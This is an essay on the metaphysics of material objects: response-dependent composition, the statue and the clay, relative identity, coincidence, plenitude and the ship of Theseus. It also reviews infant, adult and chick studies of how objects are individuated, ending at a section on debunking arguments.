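Kriegel (2008), in *Composition as a secondary quality*, explores this answer to the special composition question: roughly, some things compose a whole if and only if a normal person, in normal conditions, would have the intuition that they do. The answer is modelled on accounts of colour that say a thing is red just in case it would look red in normal conditions. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, a term that *Response-Dependence Theories* traces to Mark Johnston in 1989. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, adds that a thing must have some other property that causes us to respond as we do. For a hammer, this could be the way its head grips its handle.

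The proposal gives restrictivists an explanation they lacked of why the girders of the Eiffel Tower compose an object and the tower and the Great Pyramid don't. It doesn't require a single physical condition that separates the cases. It can also account for mountains that existed when no one was there to respond to them. According to *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995), a response-dependent account identifies redness with a disposition to produce a response, and things can have dispositions that nothing triggers. Sugar is soluble even in a dry cupboard. Likewise, the rock of an ancient mountain was disposed to strike a normal person as one thing, even though no one was there.

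Another difficulty is that people's intuitions are sometimes hesitant, so composition will sometimes be vague, which Lewis and Sider said was impossible. It is also unclear what normal conditions are for a molecule, which nobody can see. Perhaps a normal person would have the right intuition after learning how the atoms are bonded, but people usually learn the word "molecule" at the same time, so the word may influence their intuition.

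The hardest problem is saying who counts as a normal observer. Suppose one creature finds its way by smell and treats a dog and its fresh scent trail as one long object. Another lives so slowly that it barely notices dogs, but it sees an old stump and the shoots that grow from it as one continuous tree. If only human responses count, both creatures are wrong about composition wherever they differ from us. Yet they may have missed nothing about the dog or the tree except how humans respond to them.

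We could let every sort of observer count, and say that the dog and its trail compose something for the creature that perceives by smell and nothing for us. This works well for colour, since one flower can look plain to us and patterned to a bee. It works less well for existence, because we and the bee are looking at the same flower, while in the dog's case whether there is a further object at all depends on the observer. A neutral description would have to return to the particles and say which arrangements strike which creatures as units, and a nihilist can accept all of that.

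Counting only observers who judge composition correctly would not help either. The same move would make squareness response-dependent, because a thing is square if and only if a perfect judge of squares would judge that it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that on Crispin Wright's account of response-dependent qualities, the judgements of a suitable subject determine the facts. This requires that we can say who is suitable without first knowing those facts. For composition, the only obvious way to do this is to pick a species or a way of life, and it is hard to see what could justify picking one except that it is ours.

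### Translation or correction

If objects depend on concepts, learners should agree where their concepts agree, and concepts tend to follow interests. A shepherd and a wolf both have reason to keep track of individual sheep. A learner that cared only about the total weight of wool on a hillside might not divide the flock at all, and it wouldn't be mistaken. On Kriegel's proposal, agreement comes from shared responses instead, so creatures with similar senses and psychology should single out similar things. But the proposal predicts this only if we can identify normal observers without checking whether their intuitions match the majority's. Otherwise, normal observers agree by definition.

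On Thomasson's view, learners will agree about tables if they have mastered the same rules for "table" and know the same plain facts. This applies to people who speak the same language, and perhaps to a program trained on their writing. The view implies little about an infant or a crow, which must single things out by some other means.

Quantifier variance alone doesn't predict what anyone will single out. Carnap and the Polish logician could watch the same dog with the same interest and still disagree about how many objects there are. So we can't reliably tell whether two learners single out the same things by comparing what they say exists.

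When learners pick out different objects, all these views suggest looking for a translation before assuming an error. The landowner can tell the contractor to protect the oak's roots as well, because he already has a way of talking about roots. An alarm that responds only when a dog is near a tree can't represent a dog on its own, so we can translate its signal into our terms but can't translate "The dog has run off" into its terms.

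Hirsch's point about retraction helps show when translation is the wrong response. Suppose a learner treats the dog and the tree as one thing and expects the tree to follow when the dog runs. If it drops that expectation after watching a few dogs, it was mistaken, like the man with the ball. If it never expected the tree to move, and uses its single signal only to record that the two are close together, it has nothing to retract and has divided the scene differently.

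Conventionalists would find it awkward if learners with very different senses and needs picked out the same objects. They could say that the learners must share some interest, perhaps in predicting what will happen next. But if they identify that interest only after finding the agreement, they haven't predicted it. And if any learner that wants to predict its surroundings would pick out dogs and trees, whatever else it cared about, then the agreement would be mostly due to how dogs and trees behave, not to anyone's conventions.

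## Whether sameness depends on the kind of thing

On Monday a sculptor buys some clay and names it Lump. On Tuesday she shapes it into a statue, which she names David, and on Wednesday she squashes it. Lump existed before David did and survived the squashing that destroyed David. Yet anyone who looked at her table on Tuesday would have counted one thing there, so it's natural to say that David is Lump. If they are one thing, then that thing both existed on Monday and did not.

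The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution* turns the story into an argument:

1. David did not exist on Monday.
2. Lump did exist on Monday.
3. If David did not exist on Monday and Lump did, then David is not identical to Lump.
4. So David is not identical to Lump.

The third step relies on Leibniz's Law, the principle that if x and y are identical, whatever is true of x is true of y. The conclusion is awkward because it implies that two objects are in the same place on Tuesday. If each weighs five kilograms, we need to explain why a scale reads five kilograms rather than ten.

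Suppose the sculptor makes the same clay into a horse on Thursday. If the clay was David on Tuesday and is the horse on Thursday, it seems to follow that David is the horse, even though she destroyed David on Wednesday.

### Same clay, different statues

The logician Peter Geach thought it was a mistake to ask whether David and the horse are "the same" without saying the same what. *Identity and Cardinality* (Alston and Bennett, 1984) quotes his remark that "the same" is "a fragmentary expression". A kind term has to complete it, and different terms can give different answers. So x and y can be the same F but different Gs, as David and the horse are the same piece of clay but different statues.

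This view, called relative identity, also answers the original argument if each name is tied to a kind, as Geach thought. "Lump existed on Monday" then means that some piece of clay on Monday is the same piece of clay as Lump, which is true. "David existed on Monday" means that some statue on Monday is the same statue as David, which is false. The two sentences involve different properties, so we can't infer from them whether Lump and David are two things.

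Geach supported his view by comparing sameness with number. The philosopher Gottlob Frege had pointed out that if you hand someone a pile of cards and ask for the number of "these", they can't answer until they know whether you mean cards or complete packs. Geach thought that we likewise have to specify the kind of thing we mean when we say "the same".

Alston and Bennett reply that once we have picked out a and b, it is already settled whether a is b. Nobody needs to ask "not the same what?" when told that the number 15 is not Sally's new hat. They also discuss a host who shows a visitor a gold coin, melts it down, and makes another coin from the gold. When the visitor comes back and asks whether this is what he saw last time, the host may say that it's the same gold but not the same coin. On their account, she is just answering two questions, because she can't tell whether "this" meant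 the gold or the coin. That seems right, but it also supports part of Geach's view, because pointing didn't pick out one thing and the visitor needed a word like "coin" to do so.

The more serious difficulty is Leibniz's Law. Wiggins (1967), in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, shows that it rules out every case of the kind Geach describes. Applied to the sculptor's table, his argument runs:

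1. David is identical to the horse, because they are the same piece of clay.
2. David is the same statue as David.
3. Whatever is true of David is true of anything identical to David.
4. So the horse is the same statue as David.

But the horse is a different statue. The argument doesn't depend on anything special about clay. So if being the same F is identity, and identity obeys the law, nothing can be the same F as something and a different G from it.

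Geach gives up the law in its unrestricted form. On his view, being the same piece of clay guarantees sharing some properties but not others. Some relations in mathematics work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) gives the example of whole numbers that differ by a multiple of three. The numbers 2 and 11 behave alike when added and multiplied modulo three, but 2 is even and 11 is odd. Similarly, if a puppy and an old animal with a grey muzzle are the same dog, and one is a Dalmatian, then so is the other, but only the old one has a grey muzzle.

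We would then need to know which properties carry over for each kind. According to the Encyclopedia, there has been little systematic work on this. Wiggins thinks the difficulty of finding a weaker principle is a strong reason to keep the law, since we constantly rely on the law when we learn something about a person under one name and apply it to her under another.

Relativists also risk counting mere similarity as identity. Geach imagined calling two men "the same surman" if they share a surname. Two different men can be the same surman, but this only means that they are alike in a certain way. A relativist has to explain why "the same clay" is any different. Perhaps "clay" describes what something is, whereas a surname is just one of its features, but the relativist would have to defend that distinction too.

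Geach also gave up absolute identity, meaning sameness with no kind attached. He observed that things that are indistinguishable in one theory may be distinguishable in a richer one. If our language could describe people only by their incomes, for example, two people with equal incomes would be indistinguishable in it. He concluded that identity is never more than being indistinguishable in some theory. But the example assumes that there are two people, and they are still different even if the language can't express the difference. Geach also can't state a basic rule of set theory in its usual form. The rule is that sets with the same members are the same set, and "member" isn't a kind in his sense.

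A milder relativist accepts absolute identity and claims only that absolutely distinct things can be the same dog or the same clay. Molto (2014), in *The Strong Theory of Relative Identity*, finds the arguments for and against Geach's stronger theory inconclusive.

### What it takes to follow something

Wiggins agrees with Geach that we should ask "the same what?" but rejects his reason for asking it. He thinks identity is a single relation that always obeys Leibniz's Law, and that the question matters because nobody can trace a thing through time without some idea of what it is.

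Suppose you are asked to keep track of "the object" on a sculptor's table, and the object is a clay statue. If the sculptor squashes it, you won't know whether the object is gone or still in front of you. Wiggins says that terms like "object" and "space-occupier" are useless for tracking things. A useful term has to determine how to pick the thing out from its surroundings, how to recognise it later, and which changes it can survive. Philosophers call such terms, including "statue" and "piece of clay", sortals.

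People can follow a dot across a screen without knowing what it is, and the object indexes that psychologists posit seem to work this way. Wiggins could accept this, because his claim is about what would make it correct to say that the thing at the end is the same thing as the one at the start, and an index can persist whether or not that is correct.

Some kind terms apply to a thing for only part of its existence. In one of Wiggins's examples, a boy whose teachers thought him a dunce grows up to be Sir John Doe, the Lord Mayor of London. Wiggins says that Sir John was that boy but isn't any boy now. In his view, calling Sir John the same human being as the boy but not the same boy, which would be a case of relative identity, is just carelessness about tense. "Boy" covers a phase in the life of a human being, and we can use the more general term "human being" to follow him through all of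 it.

Wiggins argues that anything that goes through such a series of phases must belong to some one kind for as long as it exists. Different kind terms can apply to it, but if they trace it through time, tracing it under any of them must give the same result. Tracing under "statue" and under "piece of clay" gives different results on Wednesday, so if both terms trace something on the table, they trace two things.

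### Two things in one place

Wiggins accepted this consequence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doing so is now the most common reply to the puzzle. The clay, Lump, constitutes David, meaning roughly that David consists of it, but the two are distinct objects that coincide. A sceptic may object that distinct objects can't occupy the same place, since a person can't walk through a wall. Wiggins answers that a person and a wall share no parts, whereas David and Lump share their matter. This also explains why the scales don't show double the weight, since they weigh the shared matter only once.

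It's much harder to explain how David and Lump can differ. On Tuesday they are alike in every particle, yet only Lump could survive squashing. Lynne Rudder Baker suggests that David is a statue because of its relation to an art world in which people admire and discuss such things. But surely critics discuss it as a statue because it is one. Lump is a day older, which might explain the difference, but in Allan Gibbard's best-known example the statue and the clay have the same history. A sculptor makes the top and bottom halves of a figure separately and then joins them, creating a statue, Goliath, and a new piece of clay, Lumpl, at the same moment. Later he smashes both to bits. If he had merely squashed them, only Lumpl would have survived, even though they had the same maker and the same parts. A defender of coincidence can say that one is a statue and the other a piece of clay, but that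 is the difference we wanted to explain.

Michael Burke avoids coincidence by saying that Lump doesn't survive Tuesday. When the sculptor shapes the clay, the mere piece of clay stops existing and is replaced by a statue, which is also a piece of clay. Burke says that "statue" dominates "piece of clay" because being a statue requires a wider range of properties, aesthetic as well as physical, and the dominant kind determines what a thing can survive. But suppose an artist takes a liking to a rock, titles it Rocky, and shows it to critics. If that is enough to make an artwork, then on Burke's view it is also enough to destroy the rock. Burke answers that the rocky stuff is still there, but that won't satisfy anyone who thinks the rock itself is still there.

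### Roads through time

People who believe in temporal parts can treat David and Lump much as they treated Spruce and its fusion, as two objects that overlap in time. Here David is the part of Lump that lasts from Tuesday to Wednesday, just as the West Side Highway is part of the longer State Route 9A. David and Lump differ because Lump has earlier and later parts that David lacks.

This is a neat solution for David, but not for Goliath, which begins and ends at the same times as its clay, Lumpl. Goliath and Lumpl have all the same temporal parts, so they should be one object, but only Lumpl could have survived squashing. David Lewis replied that the meaning of "could have survived squashing" depends on the name we attach it to. When we say it of Goliath, we are talking about possible things that resemble it as a statue, and when we say it of Lumpl, about possible things that resemble it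 as a piece of clay. One object can therefore satisfy the phrase in one sense and not the other without breaking Leibniz's Law. Geach treated "David existed on Monday" in much the same way.

Fine (2003), in *The non-identity of a material thing and its matter*, argues that replies of this sort would badly disrupt how language ordinarily works. Some of the differences between a statue and its clay don't concern what could have happened. The statue might be Romanesque, although the clay is not. Lewis's defenders could say that "Romanesque" also depends on the kind we have in mind, as "good" does when we call someone a good cook but a bad driver. But if they have to say this about every proposed difference, they will need a general account of which words behave this way.

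### Cars and incars

If two objects can coincide, it's hard to see why there should be only two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "instatue", which coincides with David whenever David is indoors and stops existing when someone carries David outside. A "dinnerstatue" exists only while the sculptor is eating dinner. English has no ordinary words for these things, but it wasn't designed to list everything that exists. This is the same challenge that snowdiscalls posed for restrictivists.

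Some philosophers accept all of them. Their view, called plenitude, is roughly that there is an object for every pattern of existence that the facts allow, both over time and across the ways things might have gone. Eli Hirsch's example is the incar, which can't exist outside a garage. While a car is parked in the garage, the incar fills exactly the same space. As you back out, the incar shrinks to the part of the car still inside, and by the time you reach the road it no longer exists. The facts do rule out some objects. If the car is red, for example, nothing that fills exactly the same space is necessarily blue.

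Plenitude goes further than diachronic universalism, the view behind the klable, which guarantees an object for every career but doesn't cover what else could have happened to that object. Suppose a car spends its whole existence in one garage. The car and the incar then have the same career, like Goliath and Lumpl, and differ only in that you could have driven the car away.

Plenitude makes the difference between David and Lump less surprising. If every possible pattern of survival belongs to some object, then one object on the table will survive squashing and another won't, and "David" and "Lump" are just names we have given to two such objects. But there are then also countless other objects on the table, most of which interest nobody.

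### The ship of Theseus

The examples so far involve things of different kinds, such as a statue and some clay. The ship of Theseus is a harder case because it involves only one kind. The Athenians preserved the ship by replacing its planks as they decayed, and Plutarch reports that philosophers disagreed about whether it remained the same ship. Thomas Hobbes added a custodian who keeps the old planks and later reassembles them in their original arrangement, so that there are now two ships. Ships can survive repairs, which favours the repaired ship as the original, but they can also survive being taken apart and reassembled, which favours the one built from the old planks.

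Asking "the same what?" doesn't help much here. Griffin, who defends a theory close to Geach's, says that the repaired ship on display is the same ship as the original but a different collection of planks, while the ship in the shed is the same collection of planks but a different ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this merely asserts that the repaired ship, rather than the one in the shed, is the same ship as the original. They can't both be, because then they would be the same ship as each other, and they plainly aren't.

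Wiggins holds that no genuine sortal lets us trace one thing to two destinations. So "ship or plank-collection" is not a sortal, because if we traced the original under it, we would arrive at both the display and the shed. The repaired ship seems to have the advantage that we could have watched it continuously.

An everyday example raises a problem for that preference. Suppose we have a new sandal and a worn one, each made of a strap and a sole, and we swap their straps and then their soles. If a sandal always survives the replacement of one part, the worn sandal now consists entirely of new parts, and the new sandal entirely of worn ones. But it looks as if we have only taken two sandals apart and put them back together. One remedy is to compare each stage with the original rather than with the stage before, so that small changes can add up to a different sandal. The repaired ship would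 then stop being Theseus's ship at some point during the repairs, although it might be vague when.

Another option is to say that the repaired ship is the original only if nobody rebuilds the old one from its discarded planks. But then whether the ship on display is the one Theseus sailed depends on what someone does with those planks elsewhere. A believer in temporal parts can say instead that there were two ships all along, which shared their early stages as two roads share a stretch. An Athenian who counted one ship in the harbour on the first day would then, strictly speaking, have been wrong, because there were two.

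### One cat or 1,001

Geach thought that counting goes wrong even at a single moment. In his example, reproduced in the blog post *Geach on the Cat on the Mat Problem* (2006), the cat Tibbles sits alone on a mat and has at least 1,000 hairs. One part of her is everything except the first hair, another is everything except the second, and so on for 1,000 hairs. If we plucked out the first hair, what remained would clearly be a cat. But plucking a hair doesn't create a cat, so that part must have been a cat already. The same is true of the other 999 parts, so with Tibbles as a whole there are 1,001 cats on the mat.

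Geach's solution is that the 1,001 lumps of feline tissue are different lumps but the same cat. Since counting cats means counting different cats, there is only one. This is perhaps the strongest point in favor of relative identity, because it gives the count everyone wants without denying that any of the lumps exists or is a cat.

Van Inwagen denies that Tibbles has such parts as all-of-Tibbles-but-a-hair. Burke accepts these parts but says that no proper part of a cat is a cat, so only the largest candidate qualifies. Lewis, in *Many, but Almost One* (1993), raises a problem for this reply. Cats shed gradually, and for a while it is unclear whether a loosening hair is still part of the cat. If all 1,000 hairs are at this stage, the largest candidate is no better a candidate than the rest. We can also leave out any combination of hairs, so there are 2<sup>1000</sup> candidates, or about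 10<sup>301</sup>, rather than 1,001.

Lewis's preferred answer seems to have been that the candidates are "almost one". Any two of them overlap almost completely, so for ordinary purposes we count them as one cat. This lets him keep strict identity and Leibniz's Law, but he no longer counts cats by strict identity. It also suggests that we shouldn't compare learners too strictly. If two learners draw the edge of a cat a few hairs apart, we should still say that they have found the same animal.

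### Two learners at the sculptor's table

Suppose that on Friday the sculptor breaks a leg off the horse, throws the leg away, and models a new one from fresh clay. The horse survives the repair, but the piece of clay does not if we strictly require it to consist of exactly the same clay.

Two learners watch the table. At noon on Tuesday, Thursday and Friday, each outlines a single object, and their outlines match perfectly. But one of them sorts by pieces of clay and the other by statues:

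| | Tuesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by pieces of clay | first piece | first piece | second piece |
| Sorting by statues | David | the horse | the horse |

By Thursday, the first learner has seen one thing, which is still there, and the second has seen two, one of which is gone. By Friday both have seen two things, but they agree on the total only by accident, since the first thinks Thursday's thing is gone and the second thinks it is still on the table. We can score them as we scored the patches of the photograph, by checking for each pair of days whether they agree about whether the same thing was there on both. They disagree about Tuesday and Thursday, and about Thursday and Friday. They agree only that Tuesday's thing is not there on Friday, so they score one out of three.

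To agree about objects over time, learners need to agree about kinds, including which changes a thing of each kind can survive. It wouldn't be enough for both learners to have the word "clay", because a third learner might also sort by pieces of clay but allow a piece to survive a small replacement, and so count one thing from Tuesday to Friday.

If David and the clay coincide, or overlap like roads, neither of the first two learners has to be mistaken, because they have been following different things. Geach would say that one has kept a correct record of the clay and the other of the statues. Burke has to say that the first learner made a mistake, because on his view no piece of clay lasted through the sculpting. Plenitude allows the most objects of these views, so even a learner that treats a statue as destroyed whenever someone lifts it off the table has been following something real.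 A believer in plenitude, like a universalist, therefore needs a selection premise to explain why hardly anyone would keep such a record.

Differences of this kind show up only when something happens that one kind of thing survives and the other doesn't. If the sculptor had made David and left it alone, the two learners would have given the same answers from Tuesday onwards, and an experimenter might have concluded that they saw the same object. To find out, she would have to squash David or ask the learners what they expected to be left if she did. Similar experiments could test whether infants use kinds when they count. Such a difference would also show up, as it did with the contractor and the oak, if the sculptor hired a mover who sorted by clay, because he could press David into a box and believe that he had delivered it undamaged.

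## What infants, adults and other animals treat as one object

Infants can't say how many objects they see, so psychologists usually infer it from how long infants look. An infant who sees the same display repeatedly looks at it less and less, which psychologists call habituation. If she then looks much longer at one new display than at another, psychologists infer that she finds it more different from the old one.

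### A rod behind a block

*Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983) used this method with 32 infants about four months old. Sixteen of them watched a slanted rod slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once their looking time had fallen by half, Kellman and Spelke removed the block and showed them a complete rod and a broken one, with a gap where the block had been.

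The infants looked only 0.6 seconds longer at the complete rod than they had on the last trial with the block, but 32.2 seconds longer at the broken one. The other 16 infants had first watched a rod whose top moved while its bottom stayed still. Their looking time rose by about eight seconds for each test rod, so infants don't simply prefer broken rods. The effect in the first group was large, though most of it came from the first pair of test trials. The first group apparently took the moving rod to continue behind the block.

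They didn't do so when the rod was still. In a second experiment, with 48 infants, those who had seen a still rod behind the block looked 3.5 seconds longer at the complete rod and 4.6 seconds longer at the broken one, which is no real difference. In a third experiment, such infants noticed when the gap was larger than the block had been, which showed that they did see the rod's visible ends. Kellman and Spelke concluded that the infants had no definite impression of the hidden part. Adults see a single rod in both cases.

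Common motion can mislead. For half of the infants, what looked like one moving rod was two aligned pieces, with the gap hidden behind the block. These infants were responding to motion, which is only evidence of a connection, so their response doesn't show that perception detects which wholes exist. Newborns seem to see even the moving rod as two separate pieces, so the ability to see it as one must mature or be learned in the first few months.

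### Spelke's principles

Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, explains results like these with four principles:

- **Cohesion:** two points on visible surfaces belong to the same object only if a path of connected surface links them.
- **Boundedness:** two points belong to different objects only if no such path links them.
- **Rigidity:** if two surfaces could be separate bodies that each move rigidly, infants see them that way rather than as one body that bends.
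- **No action at a distance:** separate objects move independently, so surfaces that move together are connected unless there is a visible gap between them.

She derives continuous motion from cohesion. Two appearances are of different objects if no connected path through space and time could join them. Four-month-olds seem to respect this principle. When something disappeared behind one screen and something identical came out from behind another, but nothing crossed the space between the screens, they treated the event as involving two objects. Cheries, Mitroff and colleagues (2008), in *Cohesion as a constraint on object persistence in infancy*, describe cohesion over time as the requirement that an object keep a single boundary.

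These principles usually rule out a trog, because there is a gap between the dog and the tree or the dog moves while the tree doesn't. Spelke's own example is that a rider's head and a tree behind it could not belong to one object. But when three-month-olds saw two still objects touching, they treated them as one unit, even though the objects differed in colour, texture and shape, while adults saw two objects. So if the dog were asleep against the trunk, a three-month-old might well see the dog and the tree as a single thing until the dog moved.

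The principles also fail to separate a horse from its rider, because the two touch and move together. Spelke accepts that people need something else to divide them, such as knowledge of what horses look like.

Infants seem to find the same boundaries by touch. In one experiment that Spelke describes, four-month-olds held two rings under a cloth, one in each hand. They looked longer at a display of connected rings after holding rings that moved independently, and longer at separate rings after holding rings that were rigidly joined. Spelke suggests that one process serves both sight and touch, but allows that two processes might happen to find the same boundaries. Either way, the convergence is between two senses within a single species.

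### A duck and a ball

Wiggins thought that "object" was too general a term to help anyone trace a thing through time. In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) propose that infants' first sortal is a similar concept, "bounded physical object", which lets them count and follow things by where they are and how they move. Infants learn more specific sortals, such as "duck" and "ball", later.

Xu and Carey tested this with 48 ten-month-old infants. In the main condition, a toy duck came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a ball came out from the other side and went back, and the two kept alternating. An adult would infer that there were two toys. The experimenters then removed the screen to reveal either both toys or only one. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so if they had inferred that there were two toys, they should have looked longer when they saw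 only one.

One complication is that infants like looking at two different toys. The table gives average looking times for the three groups of 16.

| What the infants saw first | One toy | Two toys |
|---|---|---|
| No toys moving | 8.3 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| The toys taking turns | 7.3 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Both toys at once, then taking turns | 6.7 seconds | 6.8 seconds |

Seeing the toys appear one at a time made almost no difference to the infants' preference for two, but seeing both at once removed it. The infants therefore used the toys' locations, but not the difference between a duck and a ball, to work out how many toys there were. They did notice that difference, since in a further experiment with 32 infants, interest fell when one duck followed another but not when a ball followed a duck.

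Xu and Carey found that 12-month-olds passed this kind of test. *Infants' Ability to Use Object Kind Information for Object Individuation* (Xu, Carey and Welch, 1999) found the same change with a toy duck on a toy car. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two objects only if they had seen the duck move relative to the car, while 12-month-olds and adults didn't need to see this. Another group of 10-month-olds had the same trouble with a cup on a shoe. *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy* (Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor, 2000) introduced a test in which infants search by hand, so the finding doesn't rest on looking times alone.

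Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that infants learn to count by kinds at about 12 months. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suggested that younger infants might fail because they have to compare two separate events, one with the screen and one without it. If so, they should do better when the first event doesn't end. In a later study, a transparent panel stood behind the screen, so that the toys would still be behind something after the screen came down. Infants of nine and a half months then noticed that one of two toys, a ball and a block, was missing.

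Lin, Stavans and colleagues (2024) review many such results in *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects*. Ten-month-olds pass the original test with a doll and a toy dog. Nine-month-olds pass with a duck and a ball if an experimenter names each toy as it appears, and even four-month-olds pass with two tools after seeing what each is for. But 12-month-olds fail with two balls that differ in size, pattern and colour.

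The infants who fail don't seem to think that there is just one object. After 12-month-olds had seen two differently patterned cups appear in turn, they weren't surprised when the screen came down and there was no cup. Infants who had seen the same cup on both sides were surprised. The first group apparently had no expectation about what was there, so it would be a mistake to say that they had divided the scene into objects differently from adults.

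Lin and colleagues think that infants need a contrasting description for each object, and that almost any contrast is enough. They tested this with 96 infants aged 14 months, using objects that differed only in features infants that age normally fail to use. The infants passed if they had earlier seen one object supporting something and the other being supported. In a second experiment, 96 nine-month-olds were tested, and they passed if they had first seen each object among others of a similar shape.

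"Formerly a support" is not a sortal in Wiggins's sense, since it doesn't specify which changes a thing can survive. If infants can count with descriptions like that, their success with a duck and a ball doesn't show that they know what it takes for something to remain the same duck. Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) also point out that things of different kinds tend to differ in more properties than things of the same kind do. So infants may succeed because they notice many differences, not because they recognise two kinds.

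### Shape, material and language

Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) studied how children of 24 and 30 months choose between shape and material when they learn a new name, a choice related to the one between following the statue and following the clay on the sculptor's table. *The emergence of abstract ideas* (Colunga and Smith, 2003) describes the task. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar thing, gives it a made-up name such as "dax", and asks which of two other things has the same name. One matches the first in shape and the other in material. The children chose the thing with the same shape when the first was solid, and the thing made of the same material when the first was a non-solid substance such as sand or face cream.

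Colunga and Smith argue that children learn this distinction. It becomes steadily clearer between 18 and 36 months, while children are learning their first few hundred words. Most early words for solid things cover things of similar shape, though some, such as "soap", name a solid by its material. On this account, children generalise from words like "ball" and "cup" to solid things they have never seen before.

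If the distinction between objects and substances came from grammar, it should be weaker in children whose language doesn't mark it. English grammar separates words like "cup", which take "a" and a plural, from words like "sand", which don't. Japanese has no such division. In *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Early Word Meaning*, Imai and Gentner (1997) gave a version of the task to adults and to children aged two, two and a half, and four who spoke one of the two languages. They used complex objects such as a whisk, simple objects such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax, and substances such as sand in the shape of an S.

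Even two-year-olds in both groups distinguished complex objects from substances. But the groups differed on simple objects, where English speakers were more likely to extend the word to things of the same shape. A lump of wax is a hard case because its shape might be essential to what it is or might be incidental.

Japanese and English speakers may see the same objects when they look at the wax, and only make different guesses about what a new noun means. Li, Dunham and Carey (2009), in *Of Substance*, found the difference between languages again in several experiments that used new words, but not in one that didn't require people to interpret a noun. That makes it more likely that language affects how people use words for borderline things than how they perceive those things.

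### Outlines in photographs

Adults often divide up the same photograph differently, but much of their disagreement is about how much detail to include. For example, one person may outline a whole dog where another outlines its head, body and tail. For *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001) asked people to divide photographs into pieces that each represented a distinct thing, and let them choose the number of pieces. To compare the results, they needed a measure that wouldn't count extra detail as an error.

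Each point in the photograph belongs to one piece in each person's division. Their measure calculates what share of the first person's piece lies outside the second person's piece, and averages these shares over all the points. It then repeats the calculation with the two people swapped and keeps the smaller average. A score of zero means that one division only subdivides the other.

We can apply this score to the six patches in the photograph of the dog and the tree. Learner A sorted them as {1,2,3},{4,5,6}, and learner B as {1,2},{3},{4,5,6}. Each of B's groups fits inside one of A's, so B scores 0. The learner who sorted them as {1,2},{3,4,5,6} put the dog's tail with the tree, which crosses A's boundary, and scores about 0.22. Both learners have a Rand index below 1 when compared with A, so a Rand index below 1 doesn't show whether a learner made finer divisions or put a boundary in a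 different place.

Martin and colleagues found that people's divisions of the same photograph were highly consistent, but their measure of consistency was lenient. A learner that left every patch on its own, or put the whole photograph in a single group, would get a perfect score of zero when compared with anyone. The agreement is impressive only because people did neither. Each division also put every patch in exactly one group, so nobody could have outlined a trog in addition to the dog and the tree.

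In *Measuring Uncertainty in Human Visual Segmentation*, Vacher and colleagues (2023) used a more recent method that doesn't require people to draw outlines. They asked people whether two marked places in an image belonged to the same segment. From many such answers, they reconstructed how each person divided the image and how uncertain that division was in different places. People's answers varied more when the image itself was more ambiguous. So when two people draw a boundary differently, neither may be very confident about where it lies.

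### Asking people about composition

People can outline a dog without taking a view about when things compose something. In *Folk Mereology Is Teleological*, Rose and Schaffer (2017) asked ordinary people about composition more directly, using short descriptions of things that someone had brought together in various ways. People were more inclined to say that the things composed something when the result served a purpose.

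Purpose would explain why people accept a bikini as one object but not two people whose hands are stuck together. It also suggests that more people would accept a dog and a tree as one object if someone had tied them together to guard a gate. But purpose is a poor guide to what people see as one object. An infant can follow a sliding rod without knowing what it is for, and we easily see a pebble as one object even though it has no purpose.

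Korman and Carmichael (2017), replying in *What Do the Folk Think about Composition and Does It Matter?*, doubt that the answers show people thinking about purposes in the way Rose and Schaffer claim. Their doubt is reasonable, because a person who reads that some things "make up something" may think the question is whether they make up anything worth naming, and a purpose is a good reason to name something. Rose and Schaffer also concluded that metaphysicians should ignore such judgements. Osborne (2015), in *Debunking Rationalist Defenses of Common-Sense Ontology*, uses findings about perception to argue similarly against trusting common sense about objects.

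### Chicks and a common ancestor

People agree most about solid things that hold together and move separately from their surroundings. They agree less about how finely to divide a scene, whether a new word for a lump of wax refers to its shape or its material, and whether a collection with no obvious use is an object. This is roughly what we would expect if learners first pick out things that move as a unit, then rely on language and their own purposes when motion doesn't settle the question.

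Even the strong agreement doesn't show that every learner would find the same objects. Infants in Philadelphia and Boston belong to one species and inherited similar eyes and brains, so they may agree because they inherited the same fault. People may all follow connected, moving things because their ancestors did, whether or not other ways of dividing the world would have worked as well.

Chicks are a slightly more independent test, since their ancestors and ours separated more than 300 million years ago. Experimenters can also control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches, so chicks are useful to compare with artificial networks. Regolin and Vallortigara (1995), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects by Young Chicks*, used imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to a conspicuous object near it. Chicks that had imprinted on a partly hidden triangle later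 preferred a complete triangle to separate fragments. They seem to have perceived the triangle as continuing behind what covered it, as adult humans would. Four-month-old infants failed to do this with a still triangle, but the comparison isn't exact, because the chicks had lived with their triangle before the test.

Chicks' ability to recognise objects depends partly on what they have seen. In *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience with Temporally Smooth Objects*, Wood and Wood (2018) raised chicks with a single virtual object on a screen. Chicks that saw the object move smoothly could later recognise it from new angles. Those that saw its views in a jumbled order were worse at this and at telling it from other objects. So even if chicks hatch ready to look for objects, they need to see things change gradually to learn which views belong to the same object.

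This makes it less likely that people divide the world as they do because of something peculiar to human brains or language. But the common ancestor of chicks and humans already had eyes, and probably needed to find food and avoid predators. Both species may have inherited their way of finding objects from that ancestor, or evolved similar ways separately because they faced similar problems. Experiments on living animals can't easily distinguish these two explanations, and we can't infer from either one what a learner with a different history and different needs would single out.

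## Whether facts about objects explain why we see the ones we do

People may see a dog's head and tail as parts of one thing because grouping things that way helped their ancestors survive, or because they have often watched heads and tails move together. Neither explanation includes any fact about whether the head and tail compose something. Some philosophers conclude from this that our beliefs about which objects exist are unjustified. This is a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by showing that it has the wrong sort of origin. For example, if you learn that you believe it's noon only because you looked at a stopped clock, you should stop believing it, even though it may be noon.

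### Groupings that suit us

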